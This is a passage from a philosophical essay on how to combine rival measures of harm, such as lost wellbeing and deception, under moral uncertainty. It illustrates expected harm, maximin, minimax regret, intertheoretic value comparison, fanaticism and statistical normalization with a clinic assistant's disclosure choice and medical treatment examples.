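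Averaging is unaffected by a new baseline only if every score on the measure shifts by the same amount. The formal harm measures of Richens and colleagues and of Beckers and colleagues cut scores off at zero, so a new baseline can shift some scores less than others. Take *w* = 2, which makes the D scores 10, 6 and 0 in units of W. Averaging then favours telling the patient in stages. If a more lenient baseline takes 8 off each D score, with a cut-off at zero, the scores become 2, 0 and 0. The expected harms are then 1, 1.5 and 5, and averaging favours withholding the result. Without the cut-off, it would still favour telling her in stages. A designer who uses a clipped measure therefore has reason to worry about the baseline under either rule.

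A large enough shift makes the choice under maximin depend on one concept alone. If *k* is above 10, every D score is higher than every W score, and the patient's wellbeing no longer affects the choice. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) studies this problem for a firm that does worse in any recession than in any boom, so that maximin uses only the recession payoffs. The mathematician John Milnor had begun the axiomatic comparison of such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms that single out maximin don't justify leaving out the boom, because when the two ranges of payoffs don't overlap, a rule that uses only the boom payoffs satisfies the same axioms. The only axiom that compares payoffs across states requires that swapping the labels of two states make no difference, and it doesn't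 apply if no payoff can occur in both. In the case of harm, relying only on the concept with the higher scores is therefore only as well founded as the comparison of levels that made those scores higher.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, removes the zeros before it looks for the worst case. The regret of an action under a concept is its score minus the lowest score available under that concept:

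*R*ᵢ(*a*) = *H*ᵢ(*a*) − min *H*ᵢ(*b*), over all available actions *b*

The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Adding a constant *m*ᵢ to a measure changes both terms in each regret by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. Multiplying all the measures by the same positive number *r* multiplies every regret by *r*, which doesn't change which action the rule picks. So, like averaging, the rule needs the measures to share a unit but not a zero.

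In the test-result case, the lowest score on each measure is 0, so at *k* = 0 the regrets are the same as the scores. Minimax regret therefore switches at the same exchange rates as maximin, 0.6 and 3.33. At *w* = 1, however, it selects telling the patient in stages for every value of *k*. Applying the same increasing function to both measures can still change this choice. For example, adding 8 to each D score and then taking the square root of every score on both measures changes the largest regrets to about 0.8, 1.7 and 3.2, and the choice to withholding.

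The table collects these results. The first column gives a rescaling, and the last three show whether a rule's choice can change under it.

| Rescaling | What stays comparable | Expected harm | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit, separate zeros: *rH*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ | Units | Same choice | Can change | Same choice |
| One increasing function for all measures: *f*(*H*ᵢ) | Levels | Can change | Same choice | Can change |
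| Common unit, common zero: *rH*ᵢ + *m* | Units and levels | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Separate units, common zero: *r*ᵢ*H*ᵢ + *m* | Neither | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Separate units, separate zeros: *r*ᵢ*H*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ | Neither | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The classification comes from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, who apply it to sums of utility and to *leximin*, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst score. They also prove that the last two rows are equivalent: a rule that survives all the rescalings in one survives all those in the other. It may seem that agreeing on a zero would help even if the units stayed separate, but the agreement does not last. Add 1 to both measures, which keeps the zeros together, and then double D, which separate units allow.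 W has now moved by 1 and D by 2. (If nobody may move the zero at all, ranking actions by the product of their scores does survive separate units. Here, though, withholding and telling at once would both score zero and tie for least harmful.)

### How much the comparisons settle

D'Aspremont and Gevers also reason in the other direction, from what is comparable to which rules are possible. They assume that a rule can handle any set of scores, ranks two options by their own scores alone, never favours a dominated option, and treats everyone alike. If only units are comparable, the only rule left is to add up the scores. If only levels are comparable, leximin is the only rule left once two more conditions are added. People who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not always side with the best-off. Roberts adds that without the requirement to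 treat everyone alike, unit comparability leads to weighted sums. When the weights are credences, the weighted sum is expected harm.

Minimax regret needs only comparable units, but it is not a sum. The theorem does not apply to it because its ranking of two actions can also depend on the scores of other available actions. Suppose the clinic's software cannot send the full result, so telling at once is no longer possible. The lowest available D score rises from 0 to 3. The largest regret of withholding drops from 5 to 2, while that of telling in stages stays at 3. The assistant now switches from telling in stages to withholding because it lost an option it was not going to take. The choice under maximin or averaging would not change here. I would count this against minimax regret, but some people may accept it to have a rule that does not depend on the baseline.

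The usual rationale for minimax regret also fits harm concepts badly. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, observes that the rule normally assumes people later find out the true state of the world, and so learn what they missed. Bonanno's own version counts regret only where someone ends up knowing that another action would have been better. Nobody will find out on Monday whether harm is lost wellbeing or being misled. Since none of the three actions is dominated, none would cause any regret on this version, and it could not be used to choose between them. Using minimax regret for harm concepts therefore requires a different justification, perhaps that only avoidable harm should count.

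If neither units nor levels are comparable, Arrow's result applies and only dictatorial rules remain. Under such a rule, one concept settles every choice unless it ranks the options equally. In the example, the assistant would have to follow W alone or D alone. Designers can avoid this by letting the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, as many voting rules do.

### Uncertainty about probabilities is easier

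Economists already have a well-developed worst-case rule for people who doubt their own probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1989 under the name *maxmin expected utility*. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) writes it as

*U*(**x**) = min{E_π[**x**] : π ∈ *C*}

Here **x** is an option's list of payoffs, one for each state of the world, and *C* is a set of probability distributions. The rule calculates the option's expected payoff under every distribution in *C* and keeps the lowest. These expected payoffs all come from the same list **x**, so the comparison problem raised by rival definitions of harm doesn't arise here.

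Suppose the designers are sure that harm is lost wellbeing, but do not know how likely the patient is to panic. If she panics, telling her at once does 20 units of harm, measured by W, and telling her in stages does 6. If she doesn't, neither does any harm. The designers put the probability of panic somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The expected harm of telling her at once is then between 4 and 10, and that of telling her in stages is between 1.2 and 3, so the worst cases are 10 and 3. Both are amounts of lost wellbeing, so if the designers change the unit and zero of W, they become 10*r* + *m* and 3*r* + *m*, which are always in the same order.

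With rival definitions, the worst case is the largest of E[*H*₁(*a*)], …, E[*H*ₙ(*a*)]. Each of these figures comes from a different measure, which can have its own unit and zero. Treating "D is the right definition" as a state of the world would not help, because Puppe and Schlag's framework, like Milnor's, evaluates the outcomes in every state with a single utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also rely on a single utility function. One of these axioms says that a preference between two options should stay the same when both are mixed with a third option that is equally good in every state. To find a third option that is equally harmful according to W and D, the designers would already need a way to compare levels of harm between the two definitions.

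### Concepts that almost nobody believes

Since maximin does not use credences, a far-fetched concept of harm can decide the choice. Suppose a team member proposes that withholding any fact about a person from them, even for an hour, is a grave harm. On this concept, withholding the result scores 40, telling in stages 20 and telling at once 0. The others give it a credence of 0.001 and add it to the list for completeness. With *w* = 1, the worst scores are now 40, 20 and 10, so the best option under maximin changes from telling in stages to telling at once. The expected harms are about 2.54, 3.02 and 5.00, so withholding the result is still the best option under averaging.

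Averaging is less sensitive to such concepts, but it would also switch if the new concept scored withholding about 500 points higher than telling in stages. A careless choice of unit could produce a gap that large.

Ignoring credence has one advantage. Maskin lists the condition that entering the same state twice should make no difference. Maximin satisfies this condition, but equal-weight averaging does not. This matters because harm concepts, such as the causal account, come in several versions, and it is often unclear whether two versions should count as one concept or two. If the designers listed D twice and gave all three entries equal weight, the average scores would be 3.33, 3 and 3.33, and the choice would move from withholding to telling in stages. They can prevent this by splitting D's credence between the two entries, but only if they notice the duplication.

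The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule than maximin, scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best results, with a fixed weight α on the worst. Like maximin, this rule ignores credence, but it generally needs both units and levels to be comparable, while maximin needs only levels.

### Are the numbers the harm?

All of this assumes that rescaling a measure only redescribes the facts. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects that how good something is for you is not a number, just as your height is not. If all the D scores double, the D team may have halved its unit, or every action may have become twice as deceptive. The second would be a change in the world, and a rule should be free to respond to it. Sen pointed out in 1977 that his method cannot distinguish these cases.

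The method can be very restrictive as a result. Roberts gives the example of a planner who thinks that a welfare of 10 for each of two people is exactly as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Even with both units and levels comparable, the planner must then also treat 6 and 18 as exactly as good as 10 each, and so can't become more averse to inequality as it grows. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe a reasonable way of choosing that the standard framework rules out. Policy *x* gives two people 40 and 70, and policy *y* gives both of them 50. A planner prefers *x* for its higher total. If everyone's welfare really halves, the planner prefers *y*, because people are now so badly off that the worst-off must come first. But if someone then halves the unit, the numbers return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50, and the standard framework requires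 the original preference for *x*. Morreau and Weymark propose recording the scale along with the numbers, though they still want a rule to ignore a change that affects only the scale.

A designer might well want to average small harms but switch to the worst case above some danger level. If that level is itself an amount of harm, a common change of unit converts it along with the scores, and the choice stays the same. The third row of the table seems to exclude this approach because a change of unit could push the scores past the level, but that assumes the level's number stays fixed.

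Nebel uses special levels to escape Arrow's result as well. One can count how many of two levels an object exceeds, the boiling point of water and the mass of the standard kilogram, without comparing heat with weight. An assistant could similarly set a limit of 4 on W and 4 on D and pick the action that breaks the fewest limits. Withholding and telling at once each break one limit, and telling in stages breaks none. If the D team halves its unit, its limit becomes 8 and each action still breaks the same limits. So d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorems restrict designers to adding, leximin and dictatorship only for rules that treat real changes and changes of scale alike.

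Even if harms are real quantities, averaging and maximin still have to compare lost wellbeing (W) with deception (D). Treating harms as real quantities does make it clearer that *w* is the number of units of W that are as bad as one unit of D. Suppose *w* is 2. If the team measuring D halves its unit, *w* becomes 1 and the assistant acts as before. But changing *w* from 1 to 2 without changing a unit means adopting a new view about how bad deception is. If W and D are as unlike as mass and temperature, that view is a moral judgement that the designers have to defend. If lost wellbeing and being misled are bad on the same scale, there is a correct value of *w* to find.

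## Whether rival harm measures already share a unit

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether different moral theories measure value in comparable units. Most of them had theories like utilitarianism in mind, but their arguments also apply to harm concepts, and give some reason to think that some pairs of harm measures share a unit and others don't.

### The sceptics

Hudson (1989) wrote that rival theories have no common measure, and Gracely (1996) called comparisons between them "essentially meaningless". Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, quotes both and explains why the worry arises even within one theory. If someone says only that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, we learn little more than that it is considerably better. The number gets a meaning if they add, for example, that saving ten people like Edward would be exactly as good as saving 37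 like Charlotte. It is even less clear what could give such a number a meaning when the value of saving Edward comes from one theory and the value of saving Charlotte from another.

The most general sceptical argument starts from judgements about gambles. Suppose that, under one harm concept, outcome B is exactly as bad as a coin flip between A and C. The step from A to B is then as large as the step from B to C. Enough judgements like this put the concept's harms on an interval scale, but the scale's unit is arbitrary. If a harm concept consists only of these judgements, there is no fact about how its unit compares with another concept's.

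Picking a unit arbitrarily can have odd results. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden considers two theories on which only happiness matters, one ranking worlds by total happiness and the other by average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from *x* to *x*/2. It gains 6 billion times *x* on the first theory and loses *x*/2 on the second. If the two units are equal, an agent who maximizes expected value should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Multiplying average happiness by a large constant would fix this case, but the average view would then dominate when the possible population increase is small. Neither theory determines which constant to use.

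Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend acting on whichever theory one finds most credible, which requires no comparison. Hedden objects that, under this rule, someone who is 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% confident that it is monstrous, would have to do it.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the gamble argument would rule out comparisons between moral views that people make all the time. We understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic might say that Laura has only moved stealing lower in her ranking of acts, but rankings can't explain why people who doubt that animals have rights may still have good reason not to order the chicken. That reason depends on weighing how wrong eating it might be against how little they would lose by choosing something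 else.

This reply seems enough to show that some comparisons make sense. It does not tell a designer which ones.

### Cases on which two theories agree

Ross and Sepielli both suggested finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the common unit. To find such options, Sepielli looked for sets of options where the theories agree on the ratios between the differences in value.

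MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's rule can produce two different exchange rates between utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a rescuer can give each of them nine more years. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the theories agree on the ratio. For a utilitarian who counts years, each rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9. For a prioritarian who counts the square root of years lived, each is worth √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are 64, each rescue is still worth 9 to the utilitarian and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.) Sepielli gave up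 the rule because of this objection.

The same thing can happen with harm measures, even very similar ones. Richens and colleagues' measure, with "leave the person alone" as the default action, assigns a harm of 1 to killing a healthy person whose utility would have been 1. Beckers and colleagues' measure, with a default utility of 0.5, assigns that killing a harm of 0.5. Both measures assign 0.5 to killing a patient whose utility would have stayed at 0.5. On both measures, two killings of either kind are twice as harmful as one. By Sepielli's rule, one unit of Beckers and colleagues' measure therefore equals two units of Richens and colleagues' if the victims are healthy, but one unit if they are patients.

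Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for agreement in what the theories value rather than in the pattern of their numbers. Clara is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. She gives probability *p* to a theory that counts only pleasure, and the rest to a theory that counts both and includes an exchange rate between them. If she has no doubts about how valuable pleasure is, a unit of it is worth the same on both theories. The expected value of an option is then

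EV = pleasure + (1 − *p*) × beauty

where a unit of beauty is the amount worth one unit of pleasure on the second theory. A theory that counts two goods can also link two theories that count only one each.

On this approach, the two harm measures no longer conflict. Both start from the same utility function, so their common unit is one unit of the victim's utility. Their scores for killing a healthy person, 1 and 0.5, differ because they count different amounts of the loss as harm.

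The approach can still fail when several theories provide exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with some credence in each of three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty, and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory that counts it, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that people with these credences need a further belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that anyone needs such a belief.

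### Comparisons from outside the theories

Two theories can match on every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Ursula, who used to believe that wrongful acts were ten times as wrong as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally wrong. She may have concluded that omissions are worse than she thought, in which case she might feel horror at having let people die. Or she may have concluded that acts are less bad, in which case she might feel less blame towards people who have killed. Everything is ten times as wrong on the first view as on the second, so MacAskill and colleagues call the first an *amplified* version of the second.

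MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference with a *universal scale*, which exists independently of any theory. They compare it to mass. In a universe just like ours except that every object has twice the mass, the ratios between masses would be the same as in ours. If the two universes really differ, an object's mass must be more than its ratio to other masses. They think options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the same way, and that moral theories are rival claims about those amounts.

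The scale would explain what makes a comparison true, but nobody can observe values on it. MacAskill and colleagues advise treating each amplified version of a theory as a separate theory and dividing one's credence among them by intuition and argument, as elsewhere in ethics. The clinic's designers would then assign credences to possible values of *w*, the number of units of lost wellbeing (W) that are as bad as one unit of deception (D).

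The assistant's choice can depend on which harm's badness the designers hold fixed when they average over *w*. Suppose they are equally confident in W and D, and think *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If they hold the badness of lost wellbeing fixed, *w* averages 2.5. The expected harms are then 6.25 for withholding the result, 5.25 for telling the patient in stages and 5 for telling her at once, so the assistant tells her at once. If they instead hold the badness of deception fixed, a unit of lost wellbeing is worth 1 or 0.25 units of deception, which averages 0.625. The expected harms are then 2.5, 2.44 and 3.13 respectively, so the assistant tells her in stages. The designers therefore have to answer Ursula's question of whether, if *w* is higher than they thought, deception is worse or lost wellbeing matters less.

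Ross suggested instead inferring the comparison from judgements about what it would be rational to do when unsure between two theories. If the designers are confident that the assistant should tell the patient in stages when W and D are equally credible, then *w* must be between 1.5 and 2.33. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards, since we judge hedging to be right because we already have a view of the stakes.

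Riedener's *constructivism* accepts that order. On this view, comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation, under norms for forming beliefs, about what one ought to do given one's moral uncertainty. They do not exist independently of people who are morally uncertain. This view needs no universal scale, and it fits what a design team could do, which is to agree on some cases and apply the resulting *w* elsewhere. But Hedden seems right that the general strategy can only take people from a small set of judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty to a larger one. If the team disagrees about the first cases, it has no shared judgements to extend.

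Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that agents ask how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers are all strengths of one agent's desires, so they share a scale. The method also works for theories that provide no numbers. For example, someone deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly can suppose that lying is absolutely forbidden and consider how much they would still want to lie.

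The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions are not comparable. Makins replies that people compare them easily, as when they find a trip to the beach desirable if it is sunny but not if it rains. The reply is convincing, but the method measures desires rather than harm. Makins allows agents to care about morality to any degree. Two designers with the same credences could therefore arrive at different values of *w* if one minds deceiving people less, and the assistant would inherit that designer's weaker concern about deception.

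Jennifer Rose Carr (2020) tried to avoid comparing theories altogether. Carr proposed that agents have credences about how valuable each option is, whatever the true theory, and maximize expected value. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that agents still have to justify expressing their hypotheses about value in one unit. In one of Aboodi's cases, a man wondering whether he may eat fish finds one value function on Peter Singer's blog and another in an old manuscript by W. D. Ross. He has only the two functions in mind, not any theories, yet he has no reason to think that the functions share a unit.

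In Aboodi's other case, Inti makes up both hypotheses herself, and she can legitimately compare them because she keeps one unit in mind throughout. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible, and gives eating the fish a score of 1 and avoiding it −1. She then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. The frustration of not eating the fish is as bad as before, so avoiding it still scores −1, but eating it now scores −6. With equal credences, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she avoids it.

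### Different baselines, same wellbeing

Inti's case suggests that two harm measures share a unit when they are calculated from the same utility function. A designer can ensure this by calculating harm from one patient's utility function with two baselines or two tests of causation. If the designer instead takes finished measures from two papers, they are in the same position as the man with the manuscript and first have to check that both measures use the same utility function.

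Makins distinguishes two obstacles to comparing theories. In the Reference Problem, the theories are about different kinds of value, while in the Scale Problem they are about the same kind but have no fixed scale. Harm measures that differ only in baseline or causation seem to avoid both problems, because they all measure a person's lost wellbeing and their shared utility function sets the scale. A non-comparative measure can avoid them too, if it counts how many points someone's wellbeing falls below a threshold.

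The two measures of medical harm share a unit, which matters when they disagree about a decision. On both, a harm of 1 means one death per patient. Suppose Treatment 1 is unavailable, so a doctor must give Treatment 2 or nothing. The measure of Richens and colleagues, with no treatment as the default, gives a harm of 0 for no treatment and 0.1 for Treatment 2. The measure of Beckers and colleagues, with a default utility of 1, gives 0.4 for no treatment and 0.2 for Treatment 2. (No treatment scored 0.46 on this measure earlier, when Treatment 1 could also have saved people.)

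| | Harm against no treatment | Harm against a default utility of 1 | The two scores with ranges equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.4 | 0 and 1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 and 0 |

Let *c* be the credence in the first measure. With one death as the common unit, the expected harms are

no treatment: 0.4(1 − *c*)

Treatment 2: 0.1*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)

and no treatment has the lower expected harm if *c* is above 2/3. If the designers ignore the shared unit and stretch each measure so that its scores run from 0 to 1, as in the last column, the expected harms are 1 − *c* and *c*. No treatment then wins if *c* is above 1/2.

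At a credence of 0.6, the doctor gives Treatment 2 under the shared unit, with 80% survival, and nothing under equalized ranges, with 50% survival. Equalizing the ranges changes the choice because the options differ by 0.1 on the first measure and by 0.2 on the second. Stretching both differences to 1 makes a death on the first measure count for as much as two deaths on the second. Someone unsure only about baselines and causation seems to have no reason to believe that.

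A sceptic could say that the shared utility function fixes the size of each loss but not how bad the loss is as a harm. Perhaps harm is worse if the first measure is right. Let *k* be how bad a death is on the first measure compared with a death on the second. The option of no treatment then wins if *c* is above 2/(2 + *k*), which is 2/3 when *k* is 1 and 1/2 when *k* is 2. Ursula's case shows that values other than 1 are possible, but they need an argument. A change of baseline does not supply one, because it changes which deaths count as harm, not how bad a death is.

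This argument is weaker for measures that give different weights to doing and allowing harm. A designer who moves from counting allowed deaths at a tenth of their weight to counting them in full has changed how much deaths matter, as Ursula did. Comparing the two measures therefore requires choosing what to hold fixed, and the natural choice is the badness of killing.

### Deception and rights

Sepielli once suggested defining the unit of value by a paradigm case, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. The unit could be the difference between listening to music and killing for fun. MacAskill and colleagues object that an egoist and a utilitarian would judge the size of this difference very differently. A paradigm could work better for harm, because deliberately burning a healthy person's hand is a harm on the counterfactual, causal and non-comparative accounts. But the burn scores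 zero on a measure of deception, so it can't be used to set the size of a unit of deception.

Some measures of deception share a unit with lost wellbeing. The weak signaller's bluff in the war game scored 1 as lost utility and 0.9 as an effect on belief. The 1 can be averaged directly with other losses of utility, but the 0.9 is a distance between probabilities, so someone has to decide how much wellbeing it is worth. A count of rights violations needs the same kind of conversion. However, measuring only lost utility leaves out deceptions that wrong people without making them worse off, which are the ones many people object to most.

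Clara's case offers a way to find a rate. Suppose the clinic's designers are certain that lost wellbeing is a harm and have a credence of 0.5 that deception is a further harm. The expected harm of each action is then its W score plus half of *w* times its D score, where *w* comes from the view that counts both. If *w* is 2, the totals are 5 for withholding the result, 6 for telling the patient in stages and 10 for telling her at once, so the assistant withholds it. With the same *w*, telling her in stages had the lowest expected harm when the rival views were that *only* wellbeing matters and that *only* deception does. The designers therefore need to specify whether they are treating deception as a rival definition of harm or as an additional harm.

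A view that counts both harms provides a shared unit only if it contains an exchange rate between them, and it might not. MacAskill and colleagues describe Beth, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both are valuable. She is certain that if both are, no amount of one is comparable with any amount of the other. It would be strange if the two became comparable just because they belonged to rival theories. A designer who thinks that pain and the wrong of being deceived are incomparable in this way should conclude that *w* has no correct value.

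A less extreme possibility is that *w* is vague. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, suggests representing such theories with a range of numbers instead of a single one, as one would give a range for the latitude of Chile. Suppose the designers can say only that *w* lies between 1 and 2. If W and D are the rival definitions and have equal credence, then at one end of that range averaging favours withholding the result, and at the other it favours telling the patient in stages. Telling her at once is not best anywhere in the range, so even a vague rate rules out that option.

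Carr developed this approach for theories that seem only to rank options. These theories pose what Carr calls the hard problem, because a ranking can't be averaged with a number. Carr doubts that a pure ranking is ever a credible moral theory. It could place donating $5,000 to charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't show that the second gap is bigger than the first. A deception score that only ranks statements from mildest to worst has the same defect. For theories that are pure rankings, Carr expects the range to be so wide that the resulting rules exclude little beyond dominated actions.

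### When one concept outweighs everything

Even with a shared unit, a far-fetched concept of harm can decide the choice under averaging if the stakes under that concept are high enough, as it could in the clinic example. Suppose an AI system can save all eight billion people alive by telling one lie. Its designers give a credence of one in a million to a near-absolute ban on lying, on which a lie is as bad as 10¹⁶ deaths. The expected harm of lying is 10¹⁶ divided by a million, or 10 billion deaths. The expected harm of staying silent is lower, at about 8 billion deaths, so the system stays silent and everybody dies.

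Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a version with an infinite penalty, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving the lives counts as 10 and the harm from the lie as −0.01, so lying scores 9.99. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify a lie. If lying scores minus infinity on that theory, its expected value is minus infinity for any nonzero credence in the theory.

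Ross considered accepting this conclusion, or denying that people should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. If people had no credence in absolutism, nothing could count as evidence for it, not even all their intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion gives Doug no guidance, because he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Infinities then appear on both sides, so the expected value of every option is undefined.

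MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Treating the end of the world as less bad would have been an absurd response. In the same way, they argue, more really is at stake on some moral theories than on others, and those theories should count for more.

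The reply is a good one where the stakes are known. Teller's hypothesis was doubtful, but nobody doubted how bad the destruction of the planet would be compared with a cancelled test. With the ban on lying, the figure of 10¹⁶ deaths is itself in dispute. MacAskill and colleagues make a related point about Doug. He could assume that saving a life is equally valuable on both theories, which makes the lie infinitely bad on absolutism. Or he could assume that the lie is equally bad on both, which makes saving a life worth almost nothing on absolutism and a great deal on utilitarianism. They find the first assumption more natural but are not certain of it. If Doug gives the second even a small share of his credence, he should lie. With the lie costing 0.01, that share only has to exceed 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. (They write 1/99, which fits a cost of 0.1.)

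Measures built from one utility function carry much less risk of fanaticism. Neither of the medical measures can assign a patient more harm than one death. Adding a third measure of the same kind, with a credence of one in a million, would change a treatment's expected harm by at most about a millionth of a death per patient. Fanaticism becomes a danger when designers average unlike things, such as deaths and lies, and they also have the least evidence for any particular exchange rate in those cases.

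Under Makins's method, a designer could avoid the problem by not caring 10¹⁶ times as much about a lie as about a death, even if the ban is correct. Another response is to give theories an *equal say*, so that theories held with equal credence influence decisions equally, however much is at stake under each. This would protect the eight billion people from the ban on lying, but in the medical case, equalizing the ranges at a credence of 0.6 led to 30 more deaths per 100 patients.

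## Rescaling by range, variance and other statistics

Normalization gives harm measures a common unit by dividing each measure by a statistic of its own scores, such as their range. The scores then determine the exchange rate *w* between lost wellbeing (W) and deception (D), so nobody has to judge how bad a deception is. The designer still has to choose the statistic and the set of actions over which to compute it.

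### Six statistics

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six methods. Suppose a theory gives *n* options the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, with mean *x̄* and median *m*. Higher values are better, so harms enter the formulas as negative numbers. The table applies each method to the clinic assistant's three options, whose harms are 0, 3 and 10 on W and 5, 3 and 0 on D.

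| Method | Divide each value by | W | D | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max *x* − min *x* | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Max-mean | max *x* − *x̄* | 4.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| Mean-min | *x̄* − min *x* | 5.67 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Variance | √[(1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²] | 4.19 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | (1/*n*) Σ\|*x*ᵢ − *m*\| | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Mean absolute difference | (1/*n*²) ΣΣ\|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ\| | 4.44 | 2.22 | 2 |

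The variance method divides each measure by its standard deviation, which gives every measure a variance of 1. Lockhart proposed the range method. Sen and Sepielli mentioned mean-min and max-mean only to show that the choice of range was arbitrary, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the other three methods.

With equal credences and averaging, the assistant should tell the patient everything at once under mean-min, because *w* is above 2.33, and in stages under the other five statistics. When there are two options, all six statistics are proportional to the gap between them and give the same *w*. Any of the six would therefore have changed the doctor's choice between Treatment 2 and no treatment, as equalizing the ranges did.

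### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose between the methods by how well they give theories with equal credence equal influence on decisions. A careless choice of unit can easily prevent this. In Hedden's example, using equal units makes total utilitarianism outweigh the average view, almost regardless of how much credence the average view has.

A theory, however, cannot be treated unfairly in the way a person can. If little is at stake on some theory, it seems wrong to inflate its numbers. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for comparable theories, and use equal say only when theories cannot be compared. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave room for overriding true comparisons, so that a fanatical theory with tiny credence cannot decide everything.

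The more limited use fits harm better. The two medical measures share a unit, and overriding it led to more deaths. To average both measures with a deception score, a designer following MacAskill and colleagues' method would keep the shared unit, compute one variance for all the scores in that unit, and set it equal to the variance of the deception score.

Equal say rules out dividing by the maximum minus the mean (max-mean) or the mean minus the minimum (mean-min). Suppose that under one concept of harm, nine options do no harm and a tenth does 10 units, while under another, nine options do 10 units and the tenth does none. The two are mirror images, so they should be divided by the same number. Max-mean instead divides the first by 9 and the second by 1, which gives the second nine times the weight, and mean-min does the reverse.

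The range method treats mirror images alike, but fails in another case. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

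If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives. Under range normalization, a lie is therefore as bad, on the absolutist theory, as the loss of 20 billion lives. With 1% credence in absolutism, Sophie's expected loss from lying is 200 million lives, while her expected gain is just under 4 if her family has four members. Even if her credence were 0.000001%, the expected loss would be 200 lives and she would have to let her family die. A single lie spans the whole absolutist range, but the utilitarian range consists almost entirely of outcomes that Sophie will never be able to bring about.

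Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that variance does better, because it makes the gap between permissible and wrong smaller relative to the utilitarian range. Whether the gap is small enough for Sophie to save the family depends on how rare the extreme outcomes are. Suppose that half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory, and that a share *p* of options reach one of the utilitarian extremes while the rest score about zero. Sophie should lie if the lie is less bad than the loss of 396 lives (0.99 × 4 ÷ 0.01). Under variance normalization, this holds only if *p* is below about 4 in 10¹⁶, whereas with the mean absolute difference *p* need only be below 1 in 100 million. The case therefore counts against the range and favours the mean absolute difference over variance.

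### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for variance mainly through two attempts to define "equal say" precisely. In the first, each option is an axis, and a theory's values for the options are the coordinates of a point. A *uniform* theory, on which all options are equally good, cannot affect any decision. Its coordinates are all equal, so it lies on the diagonal. The further a theory lies from the diagonal, the more say it has.

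Ignoring the minus signs, W is the point (0, 3, 10). The nearest uniform point is (4.33, 4.33, 4.33), at a distance of √(4.33² + 1.33² + 5.67²) = 7.26. The distance for D is 3.56, so *w* must be 7.26 ÷ 3.56 = 2.04 to make the distances equal. The distance is always √*n* times the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

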